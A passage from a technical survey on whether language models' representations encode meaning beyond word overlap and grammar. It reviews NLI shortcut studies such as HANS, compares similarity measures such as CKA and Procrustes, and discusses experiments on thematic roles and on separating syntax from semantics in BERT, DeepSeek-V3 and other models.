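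Even a result that passed all these checks would not show whether the model's answers depend on the information, which is the third test for knowledge. Merchant and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned BERT relies on simple heuristics even though it has stronger features available. Their probes support the claim that those features are available, but the evidence that such models rely on heuristics comes from other researchers' tests of their answers. The suggestion is plausible, but a probe learns to find a feature from thousands of labelled examples, and the model's own later layers may never have learned to find it.

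These tests are also about grammar, so they bear only indirectly on knowledge in the sense used here. "The museum opened in 1931" and "The museum opened in 1951" have the same parts of speech, phrases and semantic roles, and both dates are the same type of named entity. A model could learn one date during fine-tuning and later replace it with the other without any change in its edge-probing scores.

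## Entailment models with equal scores and different rules

Merchant and colleagues suspected that fine-tuned BERT relies on crude heuristics, and studies of the entailment data and of the models' answers provide evidence that it does. These studies also found models that have the same accuracy on MNLI but follow different rules, which makes the models an unusually good test for similarity measures.

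### Clues in the second sentence

In natural language inference (NLI), a label describes how the second sentence of a pair, the hypothesis, relates to the first, the premise. A classifier that never sees the premise should therefore do no better than one that always gives the most common label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on only the words and two-word sequences of the hypothesis. Its accuracy on SNLI was 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MNLI, its accuracy was 53.9% for the kinds of text that the training set covered, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

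The clues come from the crowdworkers' writing habits. One premise in SNLI is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock". The entailed hypothesis replaces the exact description with "at least three people". The neutral one adds a motive, that she wants to provide for her family, and the contradiction contains "not". Across the dataset, generic words such as "animal" signal entailment, modifiers such as "sad" and "popular" signal a neutral pair, and "nobody" and "never" signal a contradiction. So does "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Length is another clue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions encouraged some of these habits. The example that workers saw turned two running dogs into "animals outdoors".

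Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural sentence encoder. The encoder beat the most common label on six of them. On one dataset, which other researchers had converted automatically from annotations of semantic roles, it reached 86.6%, while the best published system had reached 80.6% with both sentences. On SICK it did no better than the most common label (56.9%). However, Gururangan and colleagues note that earlier work had found shortcuts in SICK, where negation and word overlap predict the labels well. A model has to read both sentences to detect overlap.

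Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into easy pairs, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and hard pairs, which it had mislabelled, to see how much full models depend on the clues. The best of three strong models from that time scored 87.6% on MNLI's easy pairs and 64.1% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. The gap supports this, but a model that followed only the classifier's clues would get nearly all the hard pairs wrong, so to score 64.1% the model must also have relied considerably on the premise.

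The hypothesis-only baseline is also useful for difficult datasets. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a dataset collected in three rounds, a RoBERTa model trained only on that data scored 43.3% on the second round with the premise and 42.6% without it. Its accuracy on that round is hardly evidence that it can relate two sentences.

All this makes clusters of vectors weaker evidence that a model understands entailment. A model that relies only on the words "nobody" and "animal" can form separate regions for the three labels, like those Delbari and Pilehvar plotted, and put most SNLI pairs in the right region.

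### Word overlap and HANS

A model that reads both sentences can still label some pairs correctly without working out what they mean. In SNLI, 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If the three labels are equally common, a model that predicts entailment whenever the hypothesis adds no new words would be right on about 96% of those pairs.

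McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the pairs in MNLI's training set in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Of these, 2,158 are labeled as entailment and 261 are not. In 133 of the 261, only the premise has a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation. That leaves 128 pairs, out of 392,702, from which it could learn that overlap is unreliable.

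They then built HANS, a test set for three shortcuts. Each shortcut in the table is a special case of the one above it. The last two columns show the accuracy of a BERT model they fine-tuned on MNLI.

| Shortcut: treat as entailed... | Pair for which it fails | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of the premise's words | The actor was paid by the judge. / The actor paid the judge. | 95% | 16% |
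| any unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| any complete phrase or clause of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

HANS also has entailed pairs, such as the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The table's first row has the same hypothesis, so clues in the hypothesis cannot help a model tell the two pairs apart. Both premises contain all of the hypothesis's words, and only the order of the words in the premise determines the label. McCoy and colleagues generated 1,000 pairs from each of 30 templates. They used nouns that were plausible in either role, so that no label could be inferred from facts such as that a book cannot read a student.

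The same BERT model scored 84% on the MNLI test set. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", it scored 0%. People recruited online averaged 76% on HANS, and linguists averaged 97%. The online group did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, whereas the model labeled nearly every pair as entailed.

BERT may have failed even though it could tell subjects from objects. Earlier work had found that it handles subject-verb agreement, which requires that distinction. McCoy and colleagues think that MNLI's examples were not enough to teach BERT how the distinction affects entailment. To test this, they added 30,000 new pairs to the training data, built on the same 30 patterns as HANS but with none of its pairs. BERT's accuracy then rose to about 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI score barely changed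 (from 84.1% to 84.4%).

Near-perfect accuracy after such training is weaker evidence of a rule than it looks, because a model might have memorised the templates. When the researchers left subject-object swaps out of the added data, BERT still handled them perfectly. But when they left out the entailed passives, it scored 0% on them, probably because the remaining passives were all non-entailed and it had learned a new shortcut of rejecting every passive. On comparisons from a different dataset, which reverse who is nastier than whom, accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. HANS has been public since 2019, so any newer model that scores well on it may have memorised the templates.

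### One hundred versions of one model

A single fine-tuned model could fail on HANS by chance, so McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the added classifier and the order of the training examples.

The 100 models were nearly indistinguishable on MNLI's development set, where they all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, any two models agreed on 93.1% of the labels. Of the 9,815 pairs, all 100 models got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

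On the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The range was wider still within particular kinds of pair.

| Kind of non-entailed pair | Example | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Added phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. / The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
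| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. / The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. / The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

McCoy and colleagues suggest that MNLI has many equally good solutions, and that small chance differences in training determine which one a model reaches. The training data can't determine this, because so few of its pairs distinguish between the solutions.

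The models range from those that apply the overlap shortcut almost without exception to those that give it up for some sentence types, but it would be an exaggeration to say that the best ones learned the rule. All of them accepted nearly every passive pair, getting at least 99% of the entailed pairs right but no more than 4% of the non-entailed ones. Even on the swaps, the best score was 66%, only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing.

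Still, the collection is useful for studying representations because its models have the same architecture, pretraining, fine-tuning data and test score but treat word order differently. A similarity measure that reflects this difference should rate two models that treat word order alike as closer than two that don't.

According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work by Juneja and colleagues showed that splitting the 100 models by accuracy on HANS overlap pairs gives essentially the same two groups as splitting them by region of weight space. One can move between the weights of two models in the same region without the training loss rising much, but not between models in different regions. The two groups may therefore differ in many ways besides how they handle word order, and a measure that separates them could reflect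 any of these differences.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, used these 100 models, among others, to test which similarity measures are reliable. They borrowed two criteria from statistical testing. A measure is sensitive if it responds to changes that affect what a model can do, and specific if it doesn't respond to changes that have no such effect.

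They compared CKA, introduced earlier, with two other measures. For both of these, take the centred matrices X and Y from the definition of CKA, and scale each so that its squared entries sum to 1. The orthogonal Procrustes distance is what remains after rotating or reflecting X to fit Y as closely as possible:

d(X, Y) = min ‖Y − XR‖² = 2 − 2‖Y′X‖*

Here R ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches along perpendicular directions. The distance lies between 0 and 2. CKA also depends on Y′X, but its numerator sums the squares of the singular values, so the largest ones count for much more.

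The other measure comes from canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA looks for a weighted sum of units in each model such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the sentences. It then looks for a second such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on, which gives a list of correlations ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. Projection-weighted CCA, or PWCCA, averages them with weights αᵢ that are larger for directions that account for more of the first representation. The distance is

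d(X, Y) = 1 − Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ

Suppose a representation has only two uncorrelated directions, with standard deviations of 3 and 1, and a second model's representation lacks the smaller one, which held 10% of the variance. CKA is still 0.994, a distance of 0.006. The Procrustes distance is 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 2. PWCCA gives a distance of 0.25, because one of the two correlations has dropped to 0. If the smaller direction held who did what to whom, losing it would barely change CKA.

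Ding and colleagues found the same order in BERT. They removed the principal components of its last layer, from lowest variance to highest, and trained a probe on the remaining components to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They counted a loss as detectable once it exceeded the distance between two BERTs pretrained with different random seeds. PWCCA detected the loss after about 55% of the components had been removed, when the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 75%. Procrustes detected it at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%. CKA fails the sensitivity test because it detected the loss only at 97%, or roughly 745 of 768 components, when accuracy was 63% and guessing would give 50%.

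PWCCA fails on specificity. Two BERTs that differ only in their pretraining seed should have similar representations at the same depth, but PWCCA put layer 7 of one BERT further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own network. CKA put the other network's layer 7 closer than layers 4 and 10 of the same network, which are three layers away. Procrustes was in between, and needed a gap of four or five layers. PWCCA fails because CCA gives full weight to small, noisy directions. CCA's correlations are unaffected by any invertible linear change, the property that Kornblith and colleagues warned against.

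### Rank correlations with behaviour

These tests depend on intuitions about which changes matter, and different seeds do sometimes produce models that behave differently. Ding and colleagues therefore tested whether a measure's distances correlate with differences in accuracy. From a set of representations, they chose as the reference the one whose model or probe was most accurate on some task. They then computed how far each of the others was from the reference and how much less accurate it was. A good measure should rank the representations in roughly the same order by distance as by lost accuracy. The reference has to be accurate because two bad models can make different mistakes and so be far apart despite equal scores.

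The table gives Spearman rank correlations, where 1 means that the two orders are identical.

| What varied | Accuracy on | CKA | PWCCA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe: film reviews | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Probe: film reviews | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
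| Fine-tuning seed | HANS overlap pairs, non-entailed | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Entailment pairs with antonyms | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Entailment pairs with numbers | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Procrustes is always the best of the three measures or close to it, and Ding and colleagues recommend it as the most consistent. The row for HANS uses the 100 fine-tuned BERTs. Their representations all came from ordinary MNLI sentences, on which the models' answers mostly agree, but the distances between these representations partly reflected how the models would do on HANS. Models that treat word order differently therefore also differ somewhat in how they represent sentences that don't require attention to word order.

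The correlations averaged in that row differ greatly between layers. At layer 7, the correlation was about 0.65 for all three measures. At layer 12, the last layer, it was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.47 for Procrustes and 0.19 for CKA. CKA's correlation is probably so low there because the last layer separates the three verdicts, as Zhou and Srikumar's work suggests. All 100 models give nearly the same verdicts on MNLI, and a measure that gives most weight to the largest directions mainly reflects this agreement. Anyone who compared only the last layers with CKA would have concluded that the 100 models were much the same.

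The results in the last two rows of the table are discouraging. Ding and colleagues used a smaller BERT pretrained with ten different seeds and fine-tuned each version ten times on MNLI. No measure tracked accuracy well on pairs with antonyms or numbers, and for numbers most layers showed no significant correlation. Ding and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: the models' accuracies differed less on these tests than on HANS, and it may be harder to account for variation from pretraining and fine-tuning at once. The second reason would matter a great deal in practice, because researchers often compare models that different developers pretrained separately.

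### Planted shortcuts

A weakness of HANS is that nobody controlled which model adopted which rule. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tried to control this in *ReSi* by planting the shortcut. ReSi is a benchmark that applies six tests to 24 similarity measures, using language, image and graph networks. The language models are BERT, ALBERT and the newer, 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, all fine-tuned on MNLI or film reviews.

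For the shortcut test, Klabunde and colleagues added an artificial feature to each training input that could indicate the label. In one group of five models the feature was always correct, in another it was random, and in each of the other groups it was correct for a fixed share of the inputs. The more reliable the feature, the less a model needs the rest of the text. They then gave all the models the same test inputs, with random features, and compared the vectors in the last layer. The comparison should rate two models from the same group as more similar than two from different groups.

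To score a measure, they ranked all pairs of models by similarity and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve. The area is 1 if every same-group pair ranks above every mixed pair. For a random ranking, it is about equal to the share of same-group pairs, which with four groups of five models is 40 of 190, or 0.21.

The table shows results for BERT on film reviews and for ResNet18, an image classifier. Jaccard similarity, in the last row, measures how many of each input's nearest neighbours the two models share. The last column comes from a separate test in which the groups differed in how many of their training labels were random.

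| Measure | ResNet18, planted shortcut | BERT, planted shortcut | BERT, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| RSA | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Procrustes | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| PWCCA | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Jaccard | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

All of these measures separated the groups almost perfectly in the image models, but none did in BERT. Jaccard and two similar neighbour-based measures tied for the best score of all 24 on shortcuts, at 0.64, but Jaccard did poorly at separating models trained on random labels. A measure that aligns the two spaces and then takes cosines scored 0.99 on random labels but 0.54 on shortcuts.

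CKA had the best overall rank for language models across all six tests, and Klabunde and colleagues recommend either it or a related measure, distance correlation, for such models. That recommendation is reasonable for general use, but it does not apply to detecting shortcuts. CKA's rank comes partly from tasks such as telling neighbouring layers from distant ones, where it scored 0.96 on a separate set of BERT models fine-tuned without planted shortcuts or random labels. The shortcut test is more relevant to whether two models follow the same rule, and CKA did worse than RSA on that test.

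It is unclear why language models are so much harder. The ResNets were trained from scratch, so the shortcut could shape all of their layers, whereas the BERTs were already pretrained and fine-tuning changes mostly their upper layers. The BERTs also came from 25 pretraining runs with different seeds, and differences between these runs may hide the effect of the shortcut. That would fit Ding and colleagues' weak results when pretraining varied, and would explain why PWCCA, the measure most sensitive to the seed, went from the best of three on HANS to the worst of the five here. Klabunde and colleagues also compared only last layers, where CKA had been least informative about HANS, so middle layers might give a better result.

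In *Comparing Representational and Functional Similarity in Small Transformer Language Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers of several sizes, with different random seeds, on an artificial language with a nested structure. Because the correct answer to every input is known, they could compare the models' behaviour exactly on inputs unlike those in training. Models with similar representations did not always make similar predictions, and the result depended on which of a model's internal representations they compared. Noisy labels and HANS's odd sentences therefore do not fully explain the mismatch in BERT.

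### When a score separates the rule from the shortcut

The best evidence that a similarity score can do this comes from models that share their pretraining, differ widely in behaviour, and are compared at a middle layer. Even then, the correlation is 0.65, which accounts for only about 42% of the variance in the ranks. That is enough to order a large collection of models roughly, but not to decide whether one model has the rule. The score also depends on a reference model, and Ding and colleagues had to run HANS to find the most accurate model to use as the reference. That model still failed on nearly all non-entailed passives.

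A score of, say, 0.95 between two fine-tuned models has no fixed meaning here, because it depends on how many of the test sentences can tell the rule from the shortcut. Imagine two models that represent each sentence pair only by a verdict, 1 for entailed and 0 for not entailed. The first model is always right. The second also accepts every entailed pair, but wrongly accepts some others because of their word overlap. If half of the pairs are entailed and the second model's errors make up a share q of all pairs, linear CKA is the squared correlation between two columns of ones and zeros, which works out as

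CKA = (1 − 2q) / (1 + 2q)

The CKA between the two models depends on the share of pairs that contradict the overlap shortcut, even though the models and their rules stay the same. In MNLI's training set, 261 of 392,702 pairs (0.07%) contradict it, and at that share CKA is 0.997. It falls to 0.96 when 1% of the pairs contradict the shortcut and to 0.33 when a quarter do.

Ding and colleagues could find a signal in ordinary MNLI sentences because real models differ in more than their answers. That signal accompanies the difference in rules, but it may come from any other difference between the two regions of weight space. Comparing the rules themselves requires sentences for which they give different answers, and enough of them to affect the score.

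## Sentence pairs in which grammar and meaning diverge

To tell grammar and meaning apart, researchers also need sentences in which the two diverge. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) built such sentences to find out whether learning to predict words is enough for a language model to represent thematic roles, such as agent and patient. In a rescue, the agent is the rescuer and the patient is the one rescued.

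Denning and colleagues tested four models that had only been pretrained: BERT, GPT-2 Small, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Persimmon. They deliberately left out models fine-tuned on human feedback, so their results describe models before fine-tuning and don't show what fine-tuning changes.

### Opposite meanings in the same grammar

The first experiment used 94 base sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", and four versions of each.

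| Version | Roles | Grammar | Nouns and verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer. | Same | Same | Synonyms |
| The author was saved by the lawyer. | Same | Different | Same |
| The author saved the lawyer. | Reversed | Same | Same |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer. | Reversed | Different | Synonyms |

The key comparison is between the passive in the second row and the reversed sentence in the third, like that between pairs AB and AC in the earlier four-sentence example. Both sentences begin with "the author", so noun order cannot explain a difference between them.

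Denning and colleagues took each sentence's vector from the marker token in BERT and from the full stop in the other models, both of which can attend to the whole sentence. Before computing cosines between the vectors, they rescaled each unit by its mean and standard deviation over a large set of other sentences, so that a few units with extreme values would not dominate.

In all four models, the base sentence was closer to the sentence with the opposite meaning than to the passive with the same meaning. The table shows the results for the last layer. The last column gives the estimated probability that a new set of sentences would show the same order.

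| Model | z | Probability of the same order (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 8.34 | 95–100% |
| GPT-2 Small | 8.23 | 88–98% |
| Llama 2 | 6.86 | 77–91% |
| Persimmon | 7.14 | 87–97% |

With 94 sets, z cannot exceed about 8.4 in this test, so the result for BERT is almost as consistent as it could be. The finding also held in the other layers, and averaging over all tokens did not change it qualitatively.

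People made the opposite judgment, rating the passive as much closer to the base sentence than the reversed version was (z = 9.27). In this online experiment, 117 participants rated pairs from 24 of the sets on a scale from 1 to 100, with unrelated pairs mixed in to hide the purpose. The type of pair accounted for about a quarter of the variance in their ratings.

A simple calculation shows how much words, grammar and roles each mattered. Suppose that shared words add an amount w to the similarity of two sentences, shared grammar adds g and shared roles add r. The synonym version then scores g + r, the passive w + r and the reversed version w + g. In all four models, the order was

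w + g > w + r > g + r

which means that w > g > r, so words counted most and roles least. People rated the passive and the synonym version about equally, and they rated the reversed version no higher than the fourth version, which differs from the base in all three respects. On the same assumptions, r was large for people, while w and g were both close to zero.

"Grammar" covers several differences here. The passive adds the words "was" and "by", which makes it two words longer, and the structure, the added words or the length could lower its similarity to the base sentence. The comparison with people is also uneven, as Denning and colleagues acknowledge, because the participants were answering a question about similarity and the models weren't. The experiment does show that cosine similarity between sentence vectors is a poor guide to whether two sentences describe the same event, but this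 doesn't mean the models lack that information. Lampinen and colleagues found that a feature that accounts for little of the variance can still be necessary for a model's answers.

### Where BERT encodes the roles

A second experiment looked for roles that only a few units might encode. It used 50 sets of sentences about giving, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". Each set had twelve structures, each in two versions with the giver and the receiver swapped. With so many structures, a classifier can't succeed with a simple trick such as checking noun order and looking for the word "by".

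Denning and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the difference between two sentences' vectors to decide whether their roles matched. They trained it on ten structures and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible held-out pairs. Accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. The best result, from layer 5 of GPT-2, averaged between 59% and 67%, but it ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on the held-out pair. The classifier therefore did not learn a signal for roles that carried over from one structure to another.

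They had more success with attention heads. Each head computes how much every token draws on every other token, and BERT has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. The classifier received only the attention weights between the verb and the nouns. It reached 79% accuracy with the best head, in layer 11, and did nearly as well whether the two sentences had similar or very different structures. In this head, the verb and the word for the gift gave more weight to the giver than to the receiver in most structures. Several other heads also did well. For comparison, about 70% of human participants rated a pair with matching roles as more similar than a pair with reversed roles.

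So pretrained BERT computes something about roles, but little of it appears in the vector that researchers usually use to represent the sentence. This is consistent with Merchant and colleagues' high edge-probing scores on semantic roles, which came from the vectors of individual words. Denning and colleagues caution that roles are easy to guess in ordinary text, because a boy is more likely to kick a ball than the reverse. Their sentences avoid this problem, but their analysis of attention heads covers only BERT, because it requires attention in both directions. They did not alter the heads to see whether BERT's predictions changed, so it is still unknown whether BERT passes the third test for knowledge.

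### Removing grammar or meaning from a vector

If words and grammar dominate the cosine similarity between vectors, one remedy is to remove them before comparing. *Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) trains a linear map that keeps the grammatical information in frozen ELMo and BERT vectors and discards word meaning. The map should place "syrup" in "Maple syrup is delicious" near "networks" in "Neural networks are interesting", since both are subjects, and away from "syrup" in "John loves maple syrup", where it is an object.

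Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, replaced the trained map with averages. They worked mainly with DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and about 2,000 English sentences of six to ten words. The method has four steps:

1. Average the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush" have the same sequence. The meanings vary, so they should largely cancel out, which leaves a "syntactic centroid".
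2. Average the vectors of the sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. This gives a "semantic centroid", because the words and grammar vary while the meaning stays the same.
3. Remove from the sentence's vector x the part that points along the centroid c:

   x′ = x − (x·c / ‖c‖²) c

4. Measure how far this lowers the similarity between the sentences and their "syntax twins", which have the same parts of speech but unrelated meanings, or their paraphrases.

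Simply subtracting the centroid can make unrelated vectors look similar. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a cosine of 0. Subtracting a centroid of (0, 0, 5) gives (1, 0, −5) and (0, 1, −5), whose cosine is 0.96 because both now contain the same large component. The formula in step 3 leaves the two original vectors unchanged. Acevedo and colleagues saw the same artefact in the early layers of DeepSeek-V3 when they subtracted the vector of a Spanish translation from the vectors of a sentence and its paraphrase.

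To compute their similarity score, they find each original sentence's nearest neighbour among the originals and check how close the two sentences' twins are relative to the other twins. They then repeat this starting from the twins. The score is 1 if nearest neighbours always correspond and about 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated. They prefer it to CKA, which gave very weak signals in such high-dimensional spaces.

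When Acevedo and colleagues joined the vectors of the last few tokens end to end, similarity between syntax twins was above 0.7 in every layer. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, rose in the middle ones and did not clearly fall until the end. Removing the matching centroid lowered both similarities, for paraphrases mainly in the middle layers. Removing an unrelated centroid usually had a smaller effect. The exception was in the middle layers, where removing an unrelated centroid from the joined vectors also considerably lowered the similarity between syntax twins. Acevedo and colleagues do not explain this.

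The crossed comparisons are more informative about whether grammar and meaning are separable. Removing the semantic centroid hardly affected the similarity of syntax twins, but removing the syntactic centroid lowered the similarity of paraphrases, especially in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that syntax includes information that meaning depends on, such as each noun's position relative to the verb.

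They checked the effect with two other tests. In one, a linear probe classified each sentence as having one of 96 part-of-speech patterns. In the other, the correct paraphrase had to be among the three candidates with the highest cosine similarity. The table gives the best result from any layer of DeepSeek-V3.

| Removed from the vector | Correct pattern | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
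| Semantic centroid | 85% | 66% |
| Syntactic centroid | 10% | 90% |

Two smaller models, Qwen2-7B and Gemma 3 12B, showed the same pattern. However, the last row conflicts with the crossed comparison. Removing grammar made paraphrases slightly easier to find, although it had made their neighbourhoods less alike. Whether meaning depends on grammar in these vectors therefore seems to vary with the measure. Acevedo and colleagues also trained the probe on intact vectors, so despite the drop to 10%, a new probe trained on vectors without the centroid might still find the pattern in another form.

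Even in the middle layers, the two centroids together account for at most about 40% of each vector's squared length. Two-thirds of the time, the correct paraphrase still ranked in the top three after the semantic centroid was removed. Acevedo and colleagues think that averages probably capture only part of syntax and semantics, and that the vectors also encode a lot of information that isn't strictly linguistic.

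A further problem is that a translation preserves a sentence's topic as well as what it asserts. The dataset has no systematic pairs like "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer", so a model could pass the paraphrase tests by encoding only that a sentence involves a lawyer, an author and a rescue. The study therefore gives good evidence that these models partly separate grammar from something that translations share, but it does not show whether that is what a sentence asserts or just its topic. The results of Denning and colleagues make this a serious concern.

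Acevedo and colleagues did not compare any model before and after fine-tuning. Their Gemma model had only been pretrained, and they do not specify whether their DeepSeek-V3 was the base or post-trained version. They did follow the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model through pretraining. Its syntactic centroids accounted for up to about half of the squared length very early, while the semantic centroids' share grew later and more gradually. This resembles Lampinen and colleagues' finding that networks learn simple features first, although it doesn't show that one caused the other.

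### Fine-tuning on scrambled sentences

Fine-tuning might improve how a model represents meaning if word overlap is useless as a cue in the training data. Yu and Ettinger (2021) tested this in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers* by comparing BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, XLNet and XLM-RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning.

One training set was PAWS-QQP, which has 11,988 pairs of sentences with nearly the same words. The task is to classify whether the two sentences in each pair are paraphrases. For example, "There are also specific discussions, public profile debates and project discussions" and "There are also public discussions, profile specific discussions, and project discussions" are not paraphrases. A model that only counts shared words should fail on such pairs. The other training set was the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which labels the sentiment of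 215,154 phrases of various lengths.

Yu and Ettinger tested whether this training improves composition, the combining of word meanings into the meaning of a phrase. They correlated the cosines between pairs of two-word phrases with human similarity ratings. On the full set of 3,345 pairs, shared words alone can produce a high correlation, so Yu and Ettinger also used 410 pairs with the same two words in opposite orders, such as "law school" and "school law". A model that just averages fixed word vectors gives every one of these pairs a cosine of 1, so its scores can't reflect differences in the ratings.

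Training on PAWS-QQP slightly lowered the correlation on the reversed pairs in many layers for most models and types of representation. The correlation rose mainly in XLM-RoBERTa and XLNet, mostly where it had been negative. In RoBERTa, training on either dataset raised the correlation on the full set but lowered it on the reversed pairs. Fine-tuning had probably made information about individual words more prominent, but anyone who used only the full set would have concluded that it had improved how RoBERTa represented phrase meaning.

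A second test, in which a classifier had to recognise paraphrases from the phrase vectors, gave a similar result. Accuracy was over 90% on the uncontrolled data, but when every pair shared exactly half of its words, it was barely above chance, both before and after fine-tuning.

Yet the fine-tuned models did well on PAWS-QQP, with accuracies from 80% (BERT) to 91% (XLM-RoBERTa). Yu and Ettinger suspected that the models were using a shortcut. The dataset's creators had produced the pairs by swapping words and by translating sentences into another language and back. Yu and Ettinger measured how far the first swapped word had moved and divided this by the length of the longer sentence. In the pair above, "specific" moves four places in a sentence of 14 tokens, counting punctuation, which gives 0.29. Pairs with smaller values were more likely to be paraphrases. A linear classifier that received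 only this number reached 71.34% accuracy.

That result would be less impressive if 70% of the test pairs were not paraphrases, because always answering "no" would do almost as well. Yu and Ettinger's table of results does not include this baseline. Their better evidence is that the fine-tuned models also tended to answer "no" when the swapped word had moved further. The models' answers therefore correlate with the shortcut, but the correct labels do too, so this does not show that the models rely on it. Other information, perhaps further shortcuts or some sensitivity to meaning, could account for the gap between 71% and 91%.

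Training on SST gave a small, local benefit. In BERT, the highest correlation on the reversed pairs rose from about 0.2 to 0.39, with a sudden peak at the marker token in layer 4. Yu and Ettinger then trained BERT on phrases of one length at a time. Two-word phrases produced the strongest peak and six-word phrases the weakest, although the full mixture did better than any single length. Phrase length may be another reason PAWS-QQP failed, since it trains on whole sentences while the test uses two-word phrases. A model could get better at telling who did what in a sentence without changing how it represents a phrase like "school law".

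Fine-tuning on SST also changed BERT's vectors substantially, while fine-tuning on PAWS-QQP changed them little. Yu and Ettinger take the small change as a further sign that the PAWS-QQP task has a fairly trivial solution. The small change is consistent with that explanation, but Merchant and colleagues' work on parsing already showed that the size of a change is a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

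### Dividing a similarity score among named features

All these studies rely on sentences designed to separate two or three features. With more features, researchers need a way to estimate how much each contributes to the distances between vectors. Jalouzot, Sobczyk and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this on pretrained BERT in *Metric-Learning Encoding Models Identify Processing Profiles of Linguistic Features in BERT's Representations*. They were concerned that a probe can recover a feature merely because it correlates with another one that the language model uses. Including both features in a single model of the distances makes it possible to estimate the contribution of each while accounting for the other.

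For every pair of sentences, the method lists the features on which the two differ, for example 1 if the tense differs and 0 if it does not. If d is this list, the predicted distance is

D = √(d′Wd)

where W is a matrix of weights that the method learns. The entries on its diagonal weigh single features, and the others weigh combinations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that grammar has a weight of 4, roles have a weight of 1 and there are no combinations. The distance from "The lawyer saved the author" is then 2 for the passive, 1 for the reversed sentence and √5, or about 2.2, for a sentence that differs in both. These weights would reproduce the order that Denning and colleagues found for the passive and the reversed sentence.

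Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, later applied the method to 43 models from ten families. They choose W to maximize the rank correlation between the predicted and real distances. Then they shuffle one feature at a time on held-out sentences and record how much the correlation drops. The drops for all the features form the layer's profile. Two layers count as similar if their profiles are similar, even if their vectors are arranged differently.

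The 7,700 sentences come from templates and vary in 12 features. Two concern relative clauses, nine give the number, gender and frequency of three nouns, and one is the choice between the verbs "see" and "like". A middle layer of Pythia-6.9B was most similar to a layer of Mamba-790M, a much smaller model with a different architecture, because the type of relative clause dominated both layers' feature profiles. The least similar layer at that depth came from Qwen3-4B, although that model is closer to Pythia in size and architecture. Across all 43 models, release date and model family best explained the similarities. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) of the raw vectors also showed a resemblance within families but could not identify the features responsible.

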